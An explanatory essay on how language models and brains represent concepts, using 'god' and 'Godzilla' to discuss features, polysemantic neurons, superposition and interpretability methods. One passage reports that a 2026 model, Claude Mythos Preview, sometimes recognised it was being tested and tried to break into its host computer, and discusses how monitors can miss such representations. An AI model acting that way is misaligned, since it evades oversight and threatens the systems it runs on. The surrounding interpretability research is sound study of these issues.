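# Polysemantic neurons and how the concept "god" is represented in language models and human brains

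## Neurons, features and the question of a unit for "god"

A neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network performs some task. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text. The letters "god" may appear in a psalm, an oath or a review of a monster film, and the model can continue all three, so something inside it must differ from one case to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, want to identify what differs. It could be a single unit, a pattern spread over many units, or several units that each handle a narrower range of cases. Neuroscientists have asked much the same question about the brain since the 1960s.

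The question about "god" comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) describes work at the AI company Anthropic on a very small language model. The researchers had found a unit, of a kind they call a feature, that became active on uses of the word "God" and raised the probability of four continuations: "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla". The same feature therefore covered both the creator of the universe and the first half of "Godzilla". Alexander thought that a large model probably separates the two, and that this one had too few features to do so. He guessed that with more features, the unit would split into a God of religions and a God of monster names, and later into the God of Christianity, of Judaism and of philosophy.

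It is a reasonable guess, but it depends on two assumptions that aren't obvious: that these are separate concepts, and that a good representation gives each concept its own unit.

### What a neuron computes

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and predict one token at a time. A model may receive "Godzilla" as "God" followed by "zilla". After processing "God", it has only that token and the earlier text, such as a psalm or a list of Japanese films, to predict what comes next. Assigning some probability to "zilla" after "God" alone is therefore correct, regardless of what, if anything, the model represents about deities.

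The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each stage of the network adds something to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, two kinds of block add to the stream. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "guitar" can alter the vector at "god". An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each token's vector separately. One attention block and one MLP block make a layer, and large models stack dozens of layers. The model with the God feature, described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), has only one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP block.

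A neuron, in a language model, is one of these hidden units in an MLP block. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described the recipe that such units still follow: take a weighted sum of the inputs, then put the sum through a nonlinear function. For a neuron in the small Anthropic model this comes to

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the numbers that arrive from the residual stream, the w's are weights set by training, and b is a constant. The max(0, …) part turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron outputs zero unless the sum is positive. The result is a single number, the activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector of its own by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.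 In a one-layer model, no later layers come between the neurons and the score for "zilla", so researchers can list the continuations that a given feature makes more likely.

In a brain, a neuron is a nerve cell, and its activation is its firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it sends in a given time.

The activations of all 512 neurons at one token form a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space called activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons' activations. Alexander's later guide to interpretability methods on Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a three-neuron model. Researchers record the activations while the model processes various texts about cats, average them, and get perhaps [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". To measure how far a new text points that way,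 they multiply each of its three activations by the corresponding number in the average and add the results. A text that reproduces the cat average scores about 0.76, and a text that activates only the second neuron scores 0. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis, such as [1, 0, 0].

A feature is a direction of this sort that is meant to stand for one property of the input. Bricken and colleagues write the activations at a token as a sum of such directions:

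x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations, b is a constant list, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. At any one token, nearly all the f's should be zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by another group, is based on the same assumption and treats every list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

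The criteria Bricken and colleagues use for features can help judge whether one of these directions should be called "God". They want to be able to describe the inputs that activate a feature and its effects later in the network, and they want the two descriptions to agree. They also want the features together to account for a good part of what the layer does. The "-zilla" result complicates the requirement of agreement, since the feature looks religious from its inputs but its effects include one related to a film monster. Bricken and colleagues take no side on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description, though they found similar features in different models and count that as a sign of some independent existence.

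### Three ways to hold a concept

With letters for imaginary units, the three possible answers look like this:

| Scheme | "God said" in scripture | "oh my God" | "Godzilla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | A | A | none |
| One pattern over many shared units | A + B + C | A + B + D | B + E + F |
| Several narrow units per concept | A | B | C |

In the first scheme, unit A represents only "god", and silencing it would remove the concept from both scripture and oaths. If A follows the spelling, it will also be active on "Godzilla". In the second scheme, every unit also represents other things. B might also be active on Korean text, and silencing it would slightly impair the model in many contexts without removing "god" from any of them. In the third scheme, silencing A would impair the model's handling of scripture but not of oaths.

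The answer can depend on the level of description. Anthropic's God feature is a pattern over many neurons and also a single entry in a list of features, so it belongs in the second row if the units are neurons and perhaps in the first if they are features. In lecture slides from the University of Toronto, "distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons. The comparison there is with the word "moving", since an object moves relative to something. Likewise, a neuron that is active on both "God" and "Godzilla" responds to two items in a dictionary of meanings but only one in a list of letter strings.

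### From the grandmother cell to distributed codes

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each sensitive to something as complex as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name that stuck, "grandmother cell", to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a brain surgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, in any pose or picture, and destroys all of them in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands the concept of a mother and remembers the food his own mother cooked, but he no longer remembers her, and the surgeon moves on to studying grandmother cells.

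The joke itself involves thousands of cells, and Gross notes that a grandmother cell may have many duplicates. What defines it is that it responds only to its one stimulus. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, observes that neuroscientists used the term both for a cell that responds to one particular grandmother and for a cell that responds to any grandmother, and never settled whether a voice or a smell should activate it as well as a picture. A search for a "god" unit has a similar problem, because the term could mean a unit for the God of one scripture or a unit for gods in general.

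The British vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed a more careful version in 1972 as five "dogmas" (reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which signals a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolizes. Barlow thought a single cell was too little for a whole percept. William James had written in 1890 of one "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches, and Gross explains that Barlow called his small groups "cardinal" cells because cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them. Gross's own laboratory discovered monkey neurons that respond to faces. They were for some time the best evidence for anything like a grandmother cell, but Gross doubted that they qualified. Even the most selective of them usually respond to other faces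 too, though more weakly, which suggests that a group of cells identifies a face jointly.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for the rival idea in artificial networks, distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. In a local (or localist) representation, one unit stands for each thing. They granted that local representations are easier to understand, since the unit gives the theorist a "handle" to which a name can attach, but they favored distributed representations for what they can do. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, many connections from the chimpanzee pattern change slightly. Because the gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. A localist network needs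 an extra mechanism to generalize in this way.

They had an argument from arithmetic as well. Treat each possible input as a point in a space of k dimensions and let each unit respond to one zone of that space. If the zones are small and do not overlap, the accuracy of the code grows only as the kth root of the number of units, so that a million units give about ten distinguishable steps along each of six dimensions. If the zones are large, with radius r, and overlap freely, the accuracy a of a code with n units follows

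a ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

Doubling the radius in six dimensions then makes the combination of active units 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit on its own is less precise.

Two of the limits that Hinton and colleagues placed on this result bear on "god". The first is that only a few things may be present at a time, because crowded zones become hard to tell apart. The same condition applies in the modern hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. The second is that things with similar patterns should need similar effects, since overlapping patterns affect the rest of the network in similar ways. God and Allah meet this condition fairly well, as much of what follows one name in a text could follow the other. God and Godzilla share three letters but little else, and a network that gave them heavily overlapping patterns would tend to predict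 "-zilla" after "God" in a psalm. Separating them need not require a new unit, though. Slight changes to a distributed network's weights can turn one pattern into two close variants, whereas a localist network needs an all-or-nothing decision that there is a second concept and then a spare unit to represent it.

Smolensky reached a similar view by asking where the complexity of thought could lie. A single unit's operations are very simple. If its meaning were also as simple as a word's, and connections represented how closely two words are associated, the network might account for how fast people name things but could hardly answer a question or judge a sentence's grammar. He concluded that the concepts people consciously use are patterns over many units, and that a single unit's meaning is below the level of any such concept. He acknowledged that a hunch motivated this approach, and in 1988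 he thought a substantial test was probably at least a decade away.

The features described in 2023 combine ideas from both traditions. Each is a pattern over many neurons, as in Hinton's and Smolensky's accounts, but is supposed to have one nameable meaning, like Barlow's cells.

### Why it matters for reading a model

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Neuroscientists can't do this with a human brain. Despite this access, the neurons Anthropic examined had no consistent relation to what the model did. One was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Recording every neuron is therefore of little use unless researchers know which combinations of neurons to look at.

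The concept "god" is a harmless test case, but researchers use the same methods to look for deception, or for a model's awareness that it is being tested, and there the choice among the three schemes has practical consequences. If a concept has one unit, a monitor can track that unit. If the concept is a pattern, the monitor needs the right direction, which researchers can find from examples. Several narrow units are the hardest case, because a monitor built from some of them will miss the rest. The later Astral Codex Ten guide suggests that a model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, in which case a detector built from the first would miss the others. The guide also reports that Anthropic used a detector of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and found signs in 8 to 17% of cases that the model recognized it was being tested.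 If Mythos Preview also represents being tested in a way that the detector's examples did not cover, the true share is higher.

Changing a model is riskier than monitoring it. Mythos Preview sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on, and Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. According to Astral Codex Ten, suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, because it had been using them to recognize risky actions and hold back. The labels described the features' inputs well enough but were a poor guide to the effects of suppressing them. The same problem arose, at much lower stakes, with "God" and "-zilla".

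## What counts as one concept of god, and how to test a unit for it

Whether "God" and "-zilla" belong to the same concept depends partly on whether we group words by form, sense or referent. A word's form is its spelling or sound. Its sense or senses are the meanings a dictionary would list. Its referent, if it has one, is the person or thing the speaker means. "God" and "Dios" differ in form but share a sense. "The president" keeps one sense over the years while its referent changes. A unit in a language model or a brain could respond to any of the three, and it would be hard to tell which from most religious text because they occur together.

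One written form can have several senses for different reasons. Homonyms are unrelated words that are spelled the same, such as the "bark" of a tree and the "bark" of a dog. A polysemous word has several related senses, like "God" as the name of one being and "a god" as a kind of being. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as in "guitar god", and can become an established sense of the word if people repeat it often enough.

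Polysemy in words is easily confused with polysemanticity in neurons. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that poets might help, since the ambiguity of "fair" in "My true love is fair" is deliberate. Alexander replied that ambiguity in words and ambiguity in neurons are different ideas with a slight resemblance. The definitions do differ, but another reader pointed to a possible connection. In psychological experiments, "fair" meaning beautiful also weakly activates "fair" meaning unbiased, perhaps because the brain uses overlapping sets of units for the two senses. A unit that is active on both a psalm and "guitar god" could therefore be following the different senses of the English word "god", but the word's polysemy would not explain a unit that is active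 on both psalms and Korean text.

The test cases sort as follows:

| Case | Contains "god" | Concerns a deity | Relation to God in scripture |
|---|---|---|---|
| God in scripture | yes | yes | the standard case |
| The gods of Olympus | yes | yes | polysemy: a kind of being, where "God" names one being |
| "Oh my God" | yes | rarely | once an appeal to God, now mostly an exclamation |
| "Guitar god" | yes | no | metaphor |
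| "Godfather" | yes | no | compound: a sponsor at a baptism, later also a Mafia boss |
| "Godzilla" | yes | usually not | overlap in spelling |
| "Allah" | no | yes | Arabic word for God |
| "The Almighty" | no | yes | a description that serves as a name |
| "Dios" | no | yes | Spanish word for God |

A unit that follows the spelling should be active on the first six rows, and a unit for deities on the first two and the last three. Both should be active only on scripture and Olympus. Passages of scripture therefore can't distinguish a unit for deities from a unit for the letters "god", even though they are the obvious place to start looking for a god unit.

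### Where the name Godzilla comes from

The monster's Japanese name, Gojira, has nothing to do with gods. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gojira* and the article *Godzilla and the Bravo Shot* both derive it from *gorira* (gorilla) and *kujira* (whale). According to a popular story, Gojira was first the nickname of a burly employee at Toho, the studio that made the film, but the director's widow did not believe this.

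The English name "Godzilla" may contain "god" on purpose, though the evidence is a single secondhand account. Sidelong Glances of Pigeon Kicker's *DEEP DIVE* (2023) cites the liner notes of a Toho LaserDisc, which say that the producer Tomoyuki Tanaka proposed Gojira, Gozila and Godila as titles for selling the 1954 film abroad. Tanaka preferred Godila because it combined the Japanese name with the English word "god". Iwao Mori, the head of production, then doubled the "l" and added a "z". Columbia Magazine describes a 1957 Argentine poster that reads "Godilla", apparently by mistake, one letter away from Tanaka's preferred title.

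Even so, "guitar god" is a metaphor in a way that "Godzilla" is not. Someone who calls a guitarist a god is making a comparison, and a listener who misses it has misunderstood. "Godzilla" is a name that shares its first three letters with "God". The overlap suggests power, but a viewer can follow the whole film without noticing it.

*Godzilla and the Bravo Shot* recounts that islanders in the film treat the monster as a deity and include it in *kagura*, their sacred music and dance. A unit for deities should therefore respond to a description of that scene, and just as much if the text uses the name Gojira. It should not respond when Godzilla is only knocking over buildings. "Bridezilla", slang for an overbearing bride, is a useful control because it has the monster's suffix without the "god".

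### Should a god unit respond to every case?

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand many things in terms of other things, such as arguments in terms of war. If so, a reader understands "guitar god" by using the concept of a god to think of a guitarist with superhuman ability and devoted followers. Whatever carries that concept must then be active, so a god unit should respond to the phrase.

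The claim that readers use the original concept each time is the argument's weak point. They may do so with a fresh metaphor, but "guitar god" is a stock phrase, and people could store it as a separate sense meaning "superb guitarist". The argument also applies to religious language, which borrows heavily from human life when it calls God a father or a ruler. Sanders (2013), in *How the Human Mind Thinks of God*, applies to God the principle from cognitive linguistics that human thought depends on bodily human experience. If the argument holds, a unit for fathers should be active throughout the Lord's Prayer. Perhaps it should be, but then we can learn little about which concept a unit is for from its response to metaphorical uses.

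A different argument starts from Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, in which people consistently judged some members of a category to be better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. If category membership comes in degrees, as activation does, then a good god unit should be very active for God, less active for Zeus, and perhaps slightly active for a guitar god. Some gods are also better examples than others. *Good Gods Almighty* (2019), a statistical analysis of superhuman beings from 20 countries, found that those closer to the God of classical theism were more likely to count as morally good and to be the object of religious practices.

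However, being a good example of a category is different from being a member of it. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman showed in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although both fully meet the definition. Zeus could likewise be an atypical god and still fully a god. A weak response to Zeus is also hard to interpret, because a unit for the Christian God alone might respond a little to anything similar. The monkey neurons that Gross studied similarly respond weakly to faces other than their preferred one.

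Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity can't hold a category together. A plum and a lawnmower have endless properties in common. For instance, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and neither can hear well. Murphy and Medin thought people's background theories of the world determine which properties matter. Under a monotheist's theory, God and Allah may be the same being and Zeus may not exist. An anthropologist who studies superhuman agents would group all three and might add the islanders' Godzilla. The Japanese word *kami* covers gods, nature spirits and some revered ancestors, so a unit for *kami* could look polysemantic to an English speaker but monosemantic to a Japanese speaker.

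The problem with this view is that a clever researcher can think up a theory that makes almost any set of inputs one category, and then no unit would ever be polysemantic. To guard against this, researchers can write the theory down before looking at the activations, then check whether it predicts the unit's response to new inputs.

The last argument is specific to language models. Training rewards a model only for good predictions, and since "zilla" sometimes follows "God", a unit that raises the probability of both "bless" and "zilla" is useful. But one unit doesn't have to do both jobs, because training affects a unit only through the summed output of its layer, and two separate units could produce the same sum. Good prediction also requires the model to tell the two uses apart, since any probability it gives to "zilla" in the middle of a psalm is wasted. Of these arguments, this one gives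 the most direct reason to expect a unit to respond to "Godzilla", but it supports only a unit for a spelling.

### Two concepts of God in one person

Even God in scripture, the standard case in the table, may involve more than one concept. *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996) compared what university students professed about God with what they assumed while listening to stories. On a questionnaire, 94% agreed that God knows everything, can read minds and can do several mental activities at once. Nobody thought God is in only one place at a time.

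The students also heard eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy gets his leg caught between rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world but soon pushes one of the rocks so the boy can get free. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to decide whether each had been in the story. Forty-four statements were about plain facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. Another 22, none of which was in the stories, gave God human limits, such as that God had just finished answering one prayer before helping the boy. The students were right about 86.2% of the plain facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God, which means they usually misremembered these limits as part of the stories.

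To test whether any character in such stories would seem human, Barrett and Keil replaced God with Uncomp, an invented supercomputer with sensors on every square centimeter of the Earth. Accuracy rose to 49.1%, which was still poor. Some students remembered Uncomp moving, although they had just learned that it couldn't. Another group of students first answered questions about their theology, and their accuracy on the God statements was 47.3%.

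A second experiment removed the demand on memory. Eighty-one students answered with the printed stories in front of them. The scores below are each group's accuracy on the critical statements as a share of its accuracy on plain facts:

| Main character | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three invented beings with God's properties | 92.5% |
| God, after a survey about God's properties | 76.6% |
| God | 62.2% |
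| God, with instructions to imagine a being radically different from a human | 55.9% |
| Superman | 46.1% |

The students did significantly better with the invented beings than with any other character. The difference between God and Superman was significant only when a survey came first. Finally, 13 new students retold four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings added human limits to God ("The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds"), and only two added details that made God less human. Barrett and Keil concluded that people seem to have at least two parallel concepts of God, one for theology and one for everyday use. They also raised the stronger possibility that some people have only the humanlike concept and a theological vocabulary that hides it.

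Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, attributes the result to the wording of the stories. In the river story, God helps the boy "before long", "though" God was answering a prayer elsewhere. "Though" implies that distance or a second prayer ought to delay God, so competent readers infer a God with a location. Westh also points out that the students who did well with the invented beings could consult written descriptions of them, which reminded them throughout that these beings lacked human limits. These are good objections, and Westh proposed settling the matter by running the experiment again without the suggestive wording.

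Westh agrees that people have several conceptions of their gods, but disagrees about what selects among them. The Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania describe their god as humanlike in myths and identify the same god with the sky or the earth in hymns. Heiphetz and Lane (2016) conclude from a review of the field that adults clearly separate God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less so in their implicit responses. In *Attributes of God* (2016), participants attributed psychological properties to God more readily than physiological ones. Barlev (2019) discusses the suggestion that people first build their ideas of beings like God out of the concept of a person. If that is correct, a story about God should activate much of what a story about a human activates, and that overlap would not mean the unit was badly chosen.

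The passages used to test a unit therefore need to describe God in different ways. A unit could respond to the God who walks in the garden of Eden but not to the philosophers' uncaused cause. A researcher who tested it only on Bible stories would mistake it for a unit for God in general.

### Selectivity, invariance and causal role

Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds only to its concept. "Godfather" and "Godzilla" test the selectivity of a unit for deities. Invariance is the degree to which a unit responds to its concept in every form, including other words and languages and, in a brain, pictures and voices. "Allah", "the Almighty" and "Dios" test the same unit's invariance. A unit can easily have one property without the other. For example, a unit that is active only on the opening words of Genesis in English is very selective but hardly invariant.

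Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 passages, of which 100 concern a deity. Eighty of those 100 contain the string "god", and so do 40 passages that don't concern a deity.

| | Deity | No deity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "god" | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Does not contain "god" | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A unit that detects only the string would be active on 120 passages. Its precision for the concept of a deity, the share of those passages that are about a deity, would be 80/120, or about 67%. Its recall, the share of all deity passages on which it is active, would be 80/100, or 80%. Precision measures selectivity, and recall measures invariance as long as the passages cover the concept's different forms.

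These numbers are respectable for a unit whose only information about deities is a three-letter string. Its accuracy looks even better, at 99.4%, because it is wrong on only 60 of 10,000 passages, but a unit that was never active would already reach 99%. The informative passages are the 60 that contain the string without referring to a deity, or refer to a deity without containing the string, because a string detector gets all of them wrong and a true deity detector gets all of them right.

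Precision also depends on the collection. If the researcher adds film reviews until 400 passages contain "god" but don't refer to a deity, the unit's precision falls to 80/480, or about 17%, even though the unit itself hasn't changed. Because real activations are graded, the researcher also has to choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active. A higher threshold often improves precision but lowers recall.

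These measures describe what a unit responds to, but not how it affects the model's predictions. To test that, researchers can switch the unit off by setting its activation to zero and check which predictions get worse. They can also turn it up on neutral text and see which continuations become more likely. Switching off the string detector should impair predictions after "God" in both scripture and film reviews, but not predictions in passages about Allah. Turning it up should make both "zilla" and "bless" more likely. Switching off a deity unit should impair predictions in passages about either God or Allah, and turning it up should not make "zilla" more likely.

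Both interventions can mislead. If several units carry the same information, switching off one may change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it has no role. Turning a unit up far beyond its usual range may make the model behave in ways that the unit never causes in ordinary use. Still, a unit can respond perfectly to deities without any later part of the network using it, and only an intervention would reveal that.

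### Why the strongest activations mislead

Few researchers begin with 10,000 labeled passages. A common shortcut is to run a large amount of text through the model, list the inputs on which a unit is most active, and look for something they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly this can go wrong. BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each of these numbers as a neuron. (They are outputs of the final layer, so they aren't MLP neurons of the kind in the previous section.)

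The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. A researcher who looked only at Quora would have called it a song neuron. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 25 randomly chosen neurons, which averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets. They judged whether each neuron's ten most activating sentences shared a pattern, without knowing whether they were seeing a neuron's top sentences or a random set. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. They also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore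 very weak evidence that a neuron has a special meaning, since a randomly chosen direction is about as likely to produce one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by where sentences lie in BERT's 768-dimensional space. Each data set occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any given direction in one data set therefore tend to be near each other and alike. In another data set, the farthest sentences lie in a different part of the space and have something else in common. Some directions, which the researchers call global concepts, have a meaning that holds across data sets, while others have a meaning only within a single data set.

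The string detector from the invented example shows how the illusion would work with "god". If its activation were equally strong on all 120 passages, ten chosen at random would all concern a deity only about 1.4% of the time, and a researcher would probably notice a godfather or a monster among them. But if the unit were somewhat more active on old-fashioned prose, the top ten could all be psalms, and the researcher would label it "God". On a collection of film reviews, the researcher would label the same unit "Godzilla". Neither list would include the 20 deity passages that the unit missed, because the lists show only strong activations. The method therefore can't expose poor invariance, though it can expose poor selectivity if the researcher is lucky.

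Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several data sets. For a god unit, these should include some that often contain the string "god" but rarely mention deities, and some in Spanish or Arabic.

### Describing a unit with several meanings

Automated methods usually give each unit one description, which a language model writes after seeing the texts that activate the unit most. If the unit has several meanings, the description will either leave some out or be too vague to be useful. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* by generating five descriptions for each unit. Their method, PRISM, first collects about 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, spread across that range so that the strongest don't crowd out the rest. A second model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm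 sorts the vectors into five groups. A language model then reads the most activating excerpts in each group and writes a description of them.

Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, scores how polysemantic a unit is by measuring how similar its five labels are to one another. If all five labels concern time, for example, their similarity score is high, which suggests one concept. Using PRISM, they found that one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, responded to quantities, indefinite articles and opinions, although it had previously been listed as possibly monosemantic. The first two may be related, since "a" means one of something, but opinions are harder to connect to them. Seven people who rated eight units by hand mostly agreed with PRISM's scores.

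To test whether a label is accurate, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten new texts that fit it, then compared the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They measured the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for an earlier method with one label. That comparison favors PRISM because it uses only the best of the five labels. The average over all five was 0.65, about the same as the earlier method.

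PRISM would probably do better with the string detector than a list of ten passages, because it could put psalms, oaths and monster films in separate groups. But it draws only on the top 1% of passages, which is 100 out of 10,000. The string detector is active on 120, so if its 20 weakest responses were the only ones to "Godzilla", PRISM would miss the monster. The number of groups is also fixed at five, so a unit gets five labels whether it has one meaning or nine. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed number may leave out important concepts and that the method can miss rare patterns.

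*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary from neuron to neuron. A language model writes long, inclusive descriptions of what activates a neuron, then splits them into single conditions such as "activates on the # symbol in code comments". A clustering algorithm groups the conditions that mean nearly the same thing, and the system rewrites one description from each group up to five times. After each round, a separate model predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Rewriting raised the average scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

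By this count, neurons in the examined layers averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models from Google and Alibaba. The 200 neurons in each layer were the most frequently active, so the averages may not hold for neurons in general.

A description can score well and still be wrong about what a unit responds to. In the invented example, someone might describe the string detector as "active when a text concerns a deity". Over the 10,000 passages, predictions from that incorrect description would correlate with the unit's real activity at about 0.73, which is higher than any average in *NeuronScope*. The comparison with *NeuronScope* is rough, because real activations are graded and therefore harder to predict than the yes-or-no values in the example.

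It is also unclear what a count of a neuron's meanings measures. One Llama neuron had previously been described as detecting certain American towns with universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. Liu and colleagues replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These are more like three guesses at how broad one meaning is, from a single word to a whole category, than three separate meanings. A "god" neuron could get a count of three in the same way, for the token "God", the God of Christianity and the gods of any religion. A neuron that responded to three unrelated things, such as God, guitar chords and Korean verbs, would get the same count.

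## Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google model that sorts photographs into categories. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it famous, but similar neurons had been described earlier. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), a 2016 paper described "multifaceted" neurons, and in 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues showed one that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that neurons in brains also seem to respond to several kinds of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

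Headlights look a little like eyes, but nothing on a car looks like a cat's leg. If unrelated concepts share a neuron because the model has too few neurons, one that responds to both God and Godzilla may reveal nothing about how the model relates the two. If neurons combine only things with something in common, there is a reason for the overlap, such as the shared letters or the idea of an overwhelming being.

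### Storing more concepts than there are neurons

For several years the leading explanation was superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on invented data and showed that superposition can happen. Because they invented the data, they knew exactly which features it contained, which nobody knows for a real language model.

Each input is a list x of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S means that most features are absent most of the time. The network compresses x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original list:

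x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions. The constants b shift the results up or down, and ReLU is the function max(0, …) from the neuron formula. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by the feature's importance I and summed over all features and inputs. If "God" has ten times the importance of "Godzilla", the same error on "God" adds ten times as much to the total.

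Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are usually present. But as features become rarer, it starts to store more than m of them by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the least important features.

Suppose a network has to store two features, God and Korean verbs, in a single number h. It can store God as +1 and Korean verbs as −1, then recover God with ReLU(h) and Korean verbs with ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because +1 and −1 cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the method therefore works almost perfectly if both features are rare enough, whereas any purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

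### Five concepts in two neurons

In two dimensions, the toy model can store five features as the corners of a regular pentagon. The concepts below are invented, but the geometry is the model's. Each concept is an arrow of length 1, at 72 degrees to its neighbors:

| Concept | Angle | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| God | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tax law | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Korean verbs | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
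| Jellyfish | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Guitar chords | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Suppose a text is about God and none of the other four concepts. The activations are then [1, 0]. Projecting them onto the five directions gives 1 for God, 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its two neighbors, and −0.809 for each of the other two. Adding b = −0.309 to every concept lowers God to 0.691 and its neighbors to zero, and the ReLU sets the two remaining negative values to zero. Only God is left in the output, but at 0.691 instead of 1. Trained networks compensate by lengthening the arrows.

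If the text is a Korean grammar with example sentences about God, both concepts are active, and their directions are 144 degrees apart. Each scores 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the ReLU sets both to zero. The direction for tax law lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, which leaves 0.309 after the bias. The output therefore contains a weak signal for tax law, which is not in the text, and no signal for either of the text's two subjects.

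Some pairs of concepts can still be read correctly when they appear together. If God and tax law both appear, their overlap exactly cancels the bias, and the network outputs 1 for each. This works for the five pairs of neighbors, but for the other five of the ten possible pairs, the network outputs 0 for both concepts.

The pentagon arrangement works better when concepts rarely appear together. Suppose all five are equally important, independent of one another, and either absent (0) or present (1). The network could instead assign neuron A to God and neuron B to tax law, and always guess the average for the other three. If each concept appears in half of all texts, the pentagon's average loss is about 1.47, compared with 0.75 for the alternative. If each appears in 5% of texts, the pentagon has the lower loss, 0.04 compared with 0.14, because two or more concepts coincide in only about 2%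 of texts.

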